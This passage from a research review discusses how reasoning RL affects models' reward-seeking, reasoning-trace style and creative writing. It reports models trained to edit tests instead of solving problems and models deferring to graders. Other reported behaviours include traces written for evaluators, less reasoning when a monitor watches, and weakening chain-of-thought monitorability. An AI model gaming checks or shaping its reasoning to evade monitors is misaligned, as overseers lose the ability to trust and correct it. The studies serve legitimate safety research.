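Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained GPT-OSS-120B with a correctness reward on programming tasks until it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one style question, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 2 points before similar training and 15 after, so the effect varies a good deal between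 models.

The main result may not generalize, because it comes from one RL run and mostly short programming tasks, and the rise was small or mixed on two of the four principal tests. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after its RL with automatic checks and did not find the effect.

### Why some training might favour reward-seeking

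Guessing what the grader wants can earn reward in almost any task, unlike strategies that work in only one kind. *Physics of RL*, an online post, presents a toy mathematical model of this idea, which suggests that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if a model rarely reasons about reward at the start of training, enough variety can make such reasoning dominant by the end.

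If that is right, adding new kinds of task to reasoning training could make a model more useful and also more attentive to its graders. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a better way to check such arguments. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Like Soubki and colleagues' use of the Price equation, the framework treats RL as selection among traits.

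### The grader and the user

Siding with a grader can look like the opposite of sycophancy, because the model may go against what the user asked for. In one transcript from the o3 run, the user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicates that the grader rewards even ones, and the model chooses an even number.

The two habits coincide when the grader's approval depends on the user's. A reward model trained on human preferences gives higher scores to roughly what people like, so a model that tries to score well will tend to please people, with flattery if that works. Højmark and colleagues publish another transcript in which the model decides to follow the users' preference because it expects graders to reward that. Without seeing its reasoning, a reader couldn't tell this from consideration for the user.

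To test whether their method could tell the motives apart, the team trained separate versions of GPT-OSS-120B to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions on all four tests. It clearly identified the user-pleasing version on short Python tasks, but on the other three tests that version still leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that version and the original model's existing preference for graders.

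Both predictions about the correctness reward could therefore be partly right, because pleasing the user and satisfying the grading program are different goals. R1 can be harder to persuade than V3 while o3 becomes more attentive to its grader. Højmark and colleagues also expect the balance to vary with the setting, and suggest that a model might try to please the user in ordinary chat but think about graders when a task resembles its RL training.

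## Personality in the reasoning trace and in the answer

Developers often train a model's reasoning trace and its final answer differently, as DeepSeek did with R1, so one model can have two manners.

In the most detailed study of the style of reasoning traces, those of R1 and QwQ read like an argument among several voices. These voices look more like a way of searching for an answer than like personalities. The personality of final answers is harder to assess, because almost no one has given the same test to chat and reasoning models built from the same base model.

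### A trace without character training

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model, uses the same weights for its reasoning and its answers, but the two differ in tone. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) warns that the model's visible reasoning is "more detached and less personal-sounding" than its usual replies. Anthropic did not apply its standard character training to the reasoning, because it wanted the model to be free to think whatever helped it reach an answer.

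R1 shows the opposite pattern, with chatty traces and neutral answers. Reasoning training therefore doesn't consistently make traces more or less personal than answers. Which is more personal seems to depend on the developer's choices.

The contrast is also relevant to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory that an assistant's behaviour comes from a persona selected in training. Anthropic is confident that the theory explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how much it leaves unexplained. It may not explain why some traces don't sound like the assistant.

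### Counting voices in R1 and QwQ

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues compared DeepSeek's updated R1 (R1-0528) with its updated V3 (V3-0324), and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also included two Llama chat models. All six models worked through 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction following, and the chat models wrote out their reasoning too.

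Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the traces and counted four conversational behaviours: asking a question and answering it, changing perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. It also counted social roles, using a 1950 scheme for analysing small groups of people. The table shows how much more often the reasoning model's traces had each feature more than once, in percentage points:

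| Feature of the trace | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Change of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | Not listed as an increase | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |
| Asking for information, opinions or suggestions | +18.9 | +20.0 |
| Negative reactions, such as disagreement | +16.2 | +45.0 |
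| Positive reactions, such as agreement | +27.8 | +31.2 |

The paper gives the same estimate and test statistic for R1's asking and for a different measure, so one of these figures may be a copying mistake.

The comparisons use responses to the same problem and adjust for length. The adjustment assumes a particular relationship between length and behaviour, which is hard to check if one model's traces are nearly always longer than the other's.

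Gemini also divided each trace into voices. For each voice, it filled in a ten-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits and described the voice's expertise. Kim and colleagues measured how varied the N voices in a trace were on each trait by the standard deviation of their scores:

$$P_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_{ij}-\bar v_j)^2}$$

Here v is the score of voice i on trait j, from 1 to 5. A trace with one voice scores zero, so the team adjusted for the number of voices. These are the differences in variety:

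| Trait | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.57 | +0.83 |
| Agreeableness | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Openness | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| Extraversion | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.29 | −0.40 |

With two voices, the standard deviation is half the distance between their scores, so R1's extra 0.57 in standard deviation would put the voices about 1.1 points further apart on neuroticism.

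In one task, the models had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". Gemini found seven voices in R1's trace and one in V3's. One of R1's voices was inventive and outgoing. Another found fault, objecting to the addition of "deep-seated" because it wasn't in the original.

### Does the judge find people or corrections?

Kim and colleagues checked Gemini on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86). It attributed 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

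Every debate had at least two speakers, so this check can't show how often Gemini would detect several people in one person's writing. A mathematician's rough notes, full of corrections, would be a better test. Gemini's counts of conversational behaviours also agreed fairly well with a human rater's, but the rater was applying the same definitions, under which "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives even if one reasoner is correcting a slip.

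The questionnaire has a similar weakness. A line that doubts a result will probably seem neurotic, and one that rejects it will seem disagreeable. The voices varied most on these two traits, and ordinary error-checking could produce both. The voices were also all rather conscientious, as expected of text about getting a sum right.

Other results fit the idea that the voices are a way of searching. Most of the behaviours were more common on harder problems, such as graduate-level science, and rare on simple logic. The set of voices also changed with the task, from five in a chemistry problem to seven in the rewriting task, whereas a personality should vary less between tasks. The stable trait is the habit of questioning and correcting, which is part of R1's character in the trace even if the individual voices are not.

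Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion, but they argue that its social form helps the model reason. They tested this claim in two ways.

### Turning up surprise

The first test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. The team picked a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" when a speaker expresses surprise or realisation. As the model wrote each token t, they added the feature's direction d to its internal activity h, with strength s:

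$$h'_t = h_t + s\,d$$

The model then attempted 1,024 Countdown arithmetic puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy was 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at a steering strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. Positive steering increased all four conversational behaviours and made the model check its result against the target almost six more times per trace.

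This is good evidence that something connected with surprise helps the model solve puzzles. The evidence that conversational features help in general is weaker. When randomly chosen conversational features were steered, accuracy was only about 4 points higher than with random non-conversational ones. Surprise may help mainly by prompting another check, which is very useful in a puzzle where wrong attempts are easy to recognise.

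### Dialogue and monologue before RL

In the second test, Kim and colleagues trained the base model Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with PPO. The reward weighted accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1, and did not include conversation. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Self-questioning and conflict became more common, while reconciliation hardly changed. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

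Gemini identified two personas in the traces by step 120. They called themselves "we", but this is weak evidence of two personas because "we" is standard in mathematical writing and R1-Zero also used it.

The team also gave some models a round of SFT before RL. One group learned from dialogues in which two to four invented characters solved a puzzle together, and another from single-voice solutions to the same puzzles. These are their approximate accuracies during RL:

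| Model and RL step | After dialogue SFT | After monologue SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Qwen-2.5-3B without SFT eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained version. Dialogue training on Countdown also helped models learn faster than those without it when they were trained with RL on a different task, telling true political headlines from false ones.

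The dialogues may have taught models to correct mistakes as well as to converse. In a published example, the characters try a wrong route, notice the problem and recalculate, while the matching monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it. Training on monologues with the same false starts would show whether the benefit comes from having several characters or from seeing mistakes corrected.

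Kim and colleagues conclude that social reasoning emerges through RL rather than through human supervision or fine-tuning. The Qwen run supports this for a small model on one puzzle. The conclusion is doubtful for R1, because annotators had rewritten some of its cold-start traces in a conversational style before RL began.

### Personality questionnaires and their weaknesses

Researchers often give language models the personality and values questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Nobody seems to have published results on the same questionnaire for both models in a matched pair, such as V3 and R1. *CAPE* (2025) tested R1 and its 8-billion-parameter distilled model but not V3.

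A small difference between two models' questionnaire scores would mean little unless it persisted when the questionnaire was reworded. *CAPE* changes the order of the answer options, for example by listing "neutral" first instead of "strongly agree", and replaces them with phrases such as "partially aligned". *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gave a DeepSeek model a Big Five questionnaire and three reworded versions. Its average neuroticism score stayed between 17.0 and 18.5, but extraversion ranged from 43.7 to 52.1. Wording alone could therefore produce a five-point gap in extraversion between a chat model and a reasoning model, while a gap of that size in neuroticism could reflect a real difference.

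The answers also may not measure personality at all. In people, answers to Big Five questions cluster into five groups. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites work in which answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 didn't show this structure. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour. It compared six base models with their chat-trained versions and collected 27 responses to each item, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The same design would suit a comparison of chat-trained and reasoning-trained versions of the same base model.

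*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that a prompt can easily change a model's scores on personality questionnaires, and that the changed scores can predict how it performs on later tasks. The review also describes a personality profile common across models and attributes it to training that favours safe and helpful responses. V3 and R1 both had such training and shared some training examples, so they might score alike even if their traces sound very different.

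### Measuring personality inside the model

A persona vector avoids relying on what a model reports about itself. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to compute one for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. The model writes pairs of responses, one meant to show the trait and one meant to lack it, and a judge rates them to confirm the contrast. The vector at layer ℓ of the network is the average difference in internal activity over the pairs in S:

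$$x^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left(P_i^{(\ell)} - N_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Subtracting the model's activity for the response without the trait from its activity for the response with the trait gives a direction. Researchers can then measure how far a model moves in this direction during training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related measure, the Assistant Axis, which is the direction separating a model's default assistant persona from other roles it can play. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end of this axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting the drift reduced the problem.

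No one seems to have published either kind of measurement from before and after reasoning RL. Olmo 3's released checkpoints would make this possible, with separate scores for the trace and the answer. The results would need careful interpretation, since *VSPO* (2026) notes that the effects of steering with such vectors depend heavily on how researchers construct them and which layer they use, and that one vector may mix several traits.

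Kim and colleagues fed traces from R1 and V3 into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that R1's traces activated a wider range of personality-related features. But this measures how a third model responds to R1's text, not R1's own internal activity.

### Keeping an assigned role

Reasoning models seem to be worse than chat models at playing a character. In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) tested 24 models on six benchmarks. R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-mini generally did poorly, and the distilled models did worse than the models they were built from. The test includes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that can be compared with QwQ, but not DeepSeek-V3, the equivalent for R1.

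In one example, two models play Jack Sparrow, who hears that someone has stolen his boat. GPT-4 Turbo, without reasoning, answers "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced". o1-mini, which reasons first, has Sparrow pity the fool who took it. Feng and colleagues prefer the first reply, though the second also fits the character.

They also asked 17 chat models to reason step by step before answering, which tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. The results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are mixed in an interesting way:

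| Test | What it measures | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Choosing a character's motive, % correct | 61.8 | 48.5 |
| SocialBench, English style questions | Choosing behaviour that fits a character, % correct | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| CharacterEval | Chinese dialogue in character, reward model's score | 2.96 | 3.04 |
| HPD, English | Overlap with reference replies from Harry Potter | 14.1 | 15.4 |

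Reasoning made this model worse at choosing a motive but slightly improved its scores when it wrote as the character. Some other entries in the paper's tables look like copying mistakes, so small differences deserve little weight.

Where reasoning made a smaller Qwen model worse at role-playing, Feng and colleagues blame divided attention and "style drift", in which formal reasoning makes the reply formal too. *Thinking in Character* (2025) gives the same two explanations for reasoning models. It reports that models role-play much better after being trained to keep the role in mind and adapt the style of their reasoning to the scene. This suggests the problem lies in how models have learned to reason, not in reasoning itself.

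### What a trace reveals about character

A trace can reveal motives that are absent from the answer, as when o3 reasoned about its grader. But traces are incomplete. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models very often base decisions on factors that don't appear in their reasoning.

The reasoning trace may also become less complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people and programs monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

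凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that extensive reasoning without a trace would make a model's motivations harder to understand.

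Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted. Some models also show awareness of an audience in their traces. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, and that OpenAI's agents wrote much less when told that a monitor was watching. A calm or considerate trace is weaker evidence of character if the model wrote it for a reader.

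Reasoning training may explain only part of this trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a trace to more accurate text prediction in the base model and to some architecture changes. RL and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its trace shows. An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring monitorability*, found that RL didn't materially reduce how much traces revealed and that longer traces generally revealed more.

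Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for traces that help predict the model's own output. The reward needs no monitor or labelled examples, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular reader. Traces and outputs became more consistent with each other, even in models whose traces nobody had deliberately made less informative. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from the trace.

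## Creative writing by reasoning models and their chat siblings

A program can't check a short story the way it can check a sum. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task for which it is hard to build a dependable reward, and the team left such tasks out of reinforcement learning until the last 400 steps. Yet many readers praised R1's fiction when the model came out in January 2025, and even critics who disliked it found the prose striking.

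R1's writing voice probably comes more from its example data and its short round of preference rewards than from the reward for correct answers. Planning in the reasoning trace may also contribute. The evidence is thinner than for hallucination or length, because most tests of fiction rank finished models and few compare a reasoning model with its chat sibling.

### Vivid and crowded prose

The blogger nostalgebraist's 2025 essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* is about R1's fiction. Its main complaint, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026), is that R1 crams its stories with "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's phrase for flashy images that grab the reader at once. A reader might enjoy one such image but will tire of a page full of them. The examples, some from R1 and some from an experimental OpenAI model trained to write fiction, include a "jar of Sam's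 laughter".

Justis Mills, in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, asked DeepSeek for a story that a leading magazine of very short fiction might accept. (Mills doesn't say which DeepSeek model, but the timing suggests R1.) At the start, a woman called Clara finds that her shadow has come loose and coiled under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke", and she is soon whispering to it. The idea is odd enough to hold a reader's attention, but shadows, smoke and whispers are familiar story elements.

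R1's ornate style can also suit the task. In a test published by NTU (2025), a university in Singapore, four models wrote satires in the style of Lu Xun, a Chinese writer of the early twentieth century. The reviewers thought R1 came closest. Its essay, rich in symbolism and allegory, mocked people's worship of their phones by inventing a phone god. But R1 doesn't always write ornately. In another of the tests, it lost marks for an academic tone, scoring 3.5 out of 5 for clarity of expression, while OpenAI's o1 scored 4.5.

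### EQ-Bench scores

EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 is a test by the developer Samuel Paech. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes the method. Each model writes 96 pieces, three for each of 32 prompts. The prompts target skills that are difficult for models, such as humour, romance and keeping track of where characters are. A language model then marks the pieces against a rubric and compares pieces from different models in pairs. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, as in chess.

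The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives rubric scores for several reasoning models, along with their scores on another test, WritingBench:

| Model | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 8.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5 | 7.71 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 84.6 | 8.03 |
| OpenAI o1 | 81.7 | 7.69 |

QwQ-32B scored 82.4 on Creative Writing v3, only about 3 points below R1, although R1 has about twenty times as many parameters.

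Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. If scores for individual pieces have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.4. R1's lead over Qwen3 could then easily be due to chance, but its lead over o1 would probably be too large for that. However, R1 and o1 score almost the same on WritingBench, so R1's advantage over o1 depends on the test.

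Since all of these are reasoning models, their scores can't show what reasoning training added. LLM Stats lists a more helpful comparison for xAI's Grok 4.1, which has an Elo rating of 1,722 in its thinking version and 1,709 in its ordinary one. The 13-point gap means the judge would prefer the thinking version's piece about 52% of the time, so thinking made hardly any difference.

Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, the separate chat model that Qwen released after dropping its hybrid design, scored 87.5, higher than both R1 and the earlier Qwen3 with thinking on. The scores come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable, but a model doesn't need a reasoning trace to do well on this test.

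### What model judges like

A high score from a model judge may reflect the judge's preferences more than a reader's. Length bias is the best-known problem. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separate a response's win rate into desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the response, which depends on length.

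Soumik (2026) tested five judge models and found that they tended to prefer a concise response to an expanded version of it. When the shorter response had been cut off, the judges correctly marked it down in 92% to 100% of cases. The two studies are compatible if judges reward extra content but not padding. This is still a problem for fiction, because a story with more images has more content, and a judge may not assess whether the story needs them.

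Style affected the judges much more than the order of the responses did in Soumik's tests. Style bias ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the five judges, while order bias never exceeded 0.04. This suggests that how a response looks or sounds can sway a judge, but the tests mostly used general requests, so they don't prove that judges prefer ornate fiction.

According to Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, EQ-Bench truncates pieces to limit the effect of length and also swaps their order. Neither step would stop a judge from overrating an image like "a jar of laughter".

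*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues) tested how well AI judges predict which of two human-written Reddit stories people prefer. On 2,480 pairs, the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people 73% of the time. If people prefer one author's stories in 70% of comparisons, a judge that errs at random 27% of the time would pick them in only 59%, so random errors make real differences look smaller. Errors that consistently favour one style are worse, because they can create a difference where readers have no preference.

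Expert writers may disagree with the judge even more. Surge AI reports that its experts agreed with EQ-Bench's judge as little as 43% of the time. Surge sells human-made data and runs a competing leaderboard with expert judges, so it has an interest in finding fault with automatic judges.

Surge complains that ordinary users voting on sites like Chatbot Arena often spend only seconds on each comparison, which favours confident, punchy prose. They can miss continuity errors, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. The same problem may have affected R1's joint first place on Chatbot Arena. The ranking corrects for length and formatting, but not for the appeal of a striking first line, and the overall ranking covers every kind of request, not just fiction.

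### Counting stock phrases

Counting overused phrases avoids the question of taste. In Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, the researchers had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative prompts and compared the frequency f of every word and short phrase p with its frequency in human writing:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

For Gemma 3 12B, a chat model from Google, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (the method drops small words). Ratios can be this large because some names and phrases are very rare in human text. If a name appears once in a hundred million words of human text, a model that uses it about once every 1,200 words would have a ratio of about 85,000.

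Paech and colleagues found similar excesses in Mistral Small 3.2, the chat model from which Mistral made Magistral Small 1.2. They also found that models from the same family tend to overuse the same phrases. Siblings might therefore share many of their clichés, whether these come from the base model or from shared training examples. Counting phrases in both Mistral models would be a simple way to find out how many clichés survive reasoning training.

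This method would miss much of what nostalgebraist dislikes about R1. The jar of laughter is a new phrase, so it wouldn't appear on any list of overused ones. R1 repeats a type of image, an abstract thing put into a physical container, and a model can do that with different words every time.

Newer reasoning models can avoid words typical of AI writing fairly well. GPT-5 scored 74.3% on NC Bench's *AI-ism word frequency*, where a higher score means fewer such words. The average across the models tested was 31.8%.

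### How the tentacles poem follows its plan

The poem that had to end in "was tentacles all along" and its trace come from R1's SFT data. They aren't R1's own output, but R1 learned from examples like them.

The trace goes from tentacles to sea creatures, then to an underwater setting and a treasure hunt. The final plan is for two four-line stanzas with a twist at the end, and the trace lists "waves", "shadows", "caverns" and "mystery" as possible words. The poem that follows is about divers looking for a sunken chest and uses all four words.

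The plan gets the poem to its fixed last line, but each choice in the trace is the most predictable one available. The first stanza also ends with "all along", which spoils the ending a little. The twist, "It wasn't treasure... it was tentacles all along", follows the pattern "It's not X, it's Y", which Paech and colleagues found 6.3 times as often in some models' writing as in human writing.

In the tentacles example, the user never asked for rhyme, but the trace includes a claim that rhyme is important for a poem, followed by a choice of rhyme scheme. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern Branwen blames preference training for a severe loss of variety and describes models' refusal to write unrhymed poetry as one symptom. Training on the tentacles example could teach a reasoning model the same habit, along with a justification for it.

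The trace may also help explain the eyeball kicks. It includes a plan to make the imagery vivid and a note that the last line must have an impact. A model that writes down such goals before every story may apply them to every sentence.

The finished model does plan in this way. A blogger, jazzsequence, asked DeepSeek for a romance in the style of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft and published the trace, which opens with "Okay, the user wants a story with romance elements" and then discusses the difficulty of combining the two genres. A researcher could test what the planning contributes by giving R1's plans to V3 and having readers compare the resulting stories with R1's, much as Vectara did with summaries.

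### Other explanations for R1's voice

**Rewards for creative writing.** The general prompts in R1's last round of RL included creative writing and role-play. The reward model was trained on V3's judgments, which took creativity into account. If a model judge gives too much credit for style, this kind of training would encourage eyeball kicks, because under GRPO the story with the showiest images might repeatedly score highest in its group.

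R1 got fairly little of this training. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step in the earlier rounds. If it kept that number, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, less than a fifth of the 66,000 general prompts it had collected. But R1's AlpacaEval score rose sharply in the same round, so a small amount may have been enough. V3 had also been through RL with a reward model for creative writing. Writing rewards alone therefore can't explain why R1 sounds different from V3, though the two reward models may have rewarded different styles.

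DeepSeek's annotators edited R1's cold-start traces to make them conversational, which might have made its stories livelier too. This seems less likely because the same data trained R1 to keep its final answers concise and free of colloquial language, and the problems in it were mathematical or technical rather than creative.

If chat training makes prose bland, a reasoning model trained less on imitating chat answers might keep more of the base model's range. Branwen's *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* collects attempts by many models, from 2022 to 2025, to complete a poem by William Empson. He believes preference training ruined models' creative writing for a few years, and that the writing then recovered. The recovery overlaps with the arrival of reasoning models, but models improved in many other ways over the same period, and the evidence is one writer's judgement of completions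 of one poem.

Measurements of variety only partly support this explanation. In the Olmo 3 tests, the version trained with RL alone kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the finished reasoning model kept hardly more than its chat sibling. R1 is more like the finished model than the RL-only one, since it had two rounds of SFT as well as preference rewards. A story that surprises people on first reading may also be much like the next one the model writes. Someone would have to sample R1 and V3 many times on the same prompt to find out which repeats itself more.

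Sampling temperature is a poor explanation for the strangeness of R1's prose. A high temperature can make prose stranger, but DeepSeek used moderate temperatures both in its tests of R1 and in the last round of RL.

Other sampling settings can still distort comparisons. For writing tests in thinking mode, Qwen gave its Qwen3 models a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. Before other settings apply, this reduces a used token's probability relative to an unused one by a factor of about 4.5. The penalty makes a model vary its vocabulary, so part of the variety in Qwen3's test stories came from the settings rather than from training.

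### The March 2025 update of V3

DeepSeek's March 2025 chat model, V3-0324, offers a partial test of these explanations. It shares a base with the original V3 and R1, and its post-training drew on R1's methods, but it normally answers without a reasoning trace. It should sound much like the original V3 if R1's voice depends on planning, and more like R1 if the voice comes from data and rewards.

On Vectara's summarization test, V3-0324's hallucination rate was closer to the updated R1's than to the original V3's. This suggests that a chat model can take on a reasoning model's habits without producing a reasoning trace, though the test doesn't measure prose style.

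For fiction, the available numbers compare V3-0324 with later models. NC Bench's *Sentence opener variety* scores how much models vary the way they begin sentences, over 18 writing scenarios:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | Chat | 77.8% |
| V3.1 | Hybrid | 51.6% |
| V3.2 | Later model based on V3.1 | 47.8% |

Sentence openings became less varied after DeepSeek merged its chat and reasoning lines. Reasoning training could be the cause, but so could any other change to the data. The benchmark is anonymous and uses few scenarios, and sentence openings are only a small part of a voice. A blind test in which readers match unlabelled stories by V3-0324 to either R1 or the original V3 would be much more informative.

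### Training on the writing itself

Some researchers train models on prose style directly. Paech and colleagues developed a method called final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which targets overused phrases one at a time:

1. A program watches the model write. When a listed phrase appears, it goes back to the first token of the phrase, such as "Elara", and makes that token less likely.
2. The model chooses again. The program records the rejected token and several plausible replacements, such as "Nadia" and "Freya".
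3. Training raises the replacements above the rejected token by a set margin, and penalises large changes to the scores of all other tokens.

With Gemma 3 12B, this removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases. Writing quality, as scored by GPT-5, stayed within 1% of the original model's, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed within 1% to 3%. Training with DPO on the same pairs removed slightly fewer phrases, lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points, and made the model's vocabulary less varied.

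FTPO mainly removes bad habits, and it isn't RL. To reward good writing in RL, a developer needs a judge. Fein and colleagues used 43,827 pairs of stories to train reward models that matched people's choices 78% of the time, 5 points better than Claude. A model in training would have many chances to exploit the remaining errors, as R1 did with its helpfulness reward. Another approach, listed in Branwen's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, is Chakrabarty and colleagues' *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), which bases the reward on edits to the writing.

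Qwen shaped Qwen3's voice even at the reasoning stage by removing examples with unsuitable shifts of style from the QwQ responses it used for the cold start. The reasoning RL that followed used only 3,995 problems. Qwen then added SFT examples that included creative writing and role-play for the non-thinking mode, and a final round of RL on more than 20 kinds of task, in which a reward model trained on human preferences encouraged more engaging responses. The thinking mode's score of 84.6 on EQ-Bench therefore came after a good deal of training that had nothing to do with correct answers.

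Training aimed at writing probably changes a model's voice more than reasoning RL does. FTPO removed most of a model's stock phrases while barely affecting its mathematics, and R1's preference scores rose far more in the round that included writing prompts than in the earlier round of reasoning RL. But these results come from different models and measures. A proper comparison would be to train two copies of one chat model, one on mathematics and one with a writing reward, and ask readers which copy's stories had changed more.

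OpenAI trained its experimental model specifically for fiction, and critics found the same eyeball kicks in its stories as in R1's. If its training rewarded prose that makes a strong first impression, that kind of reward may select for the crowded style, with or without any training in mathematics.
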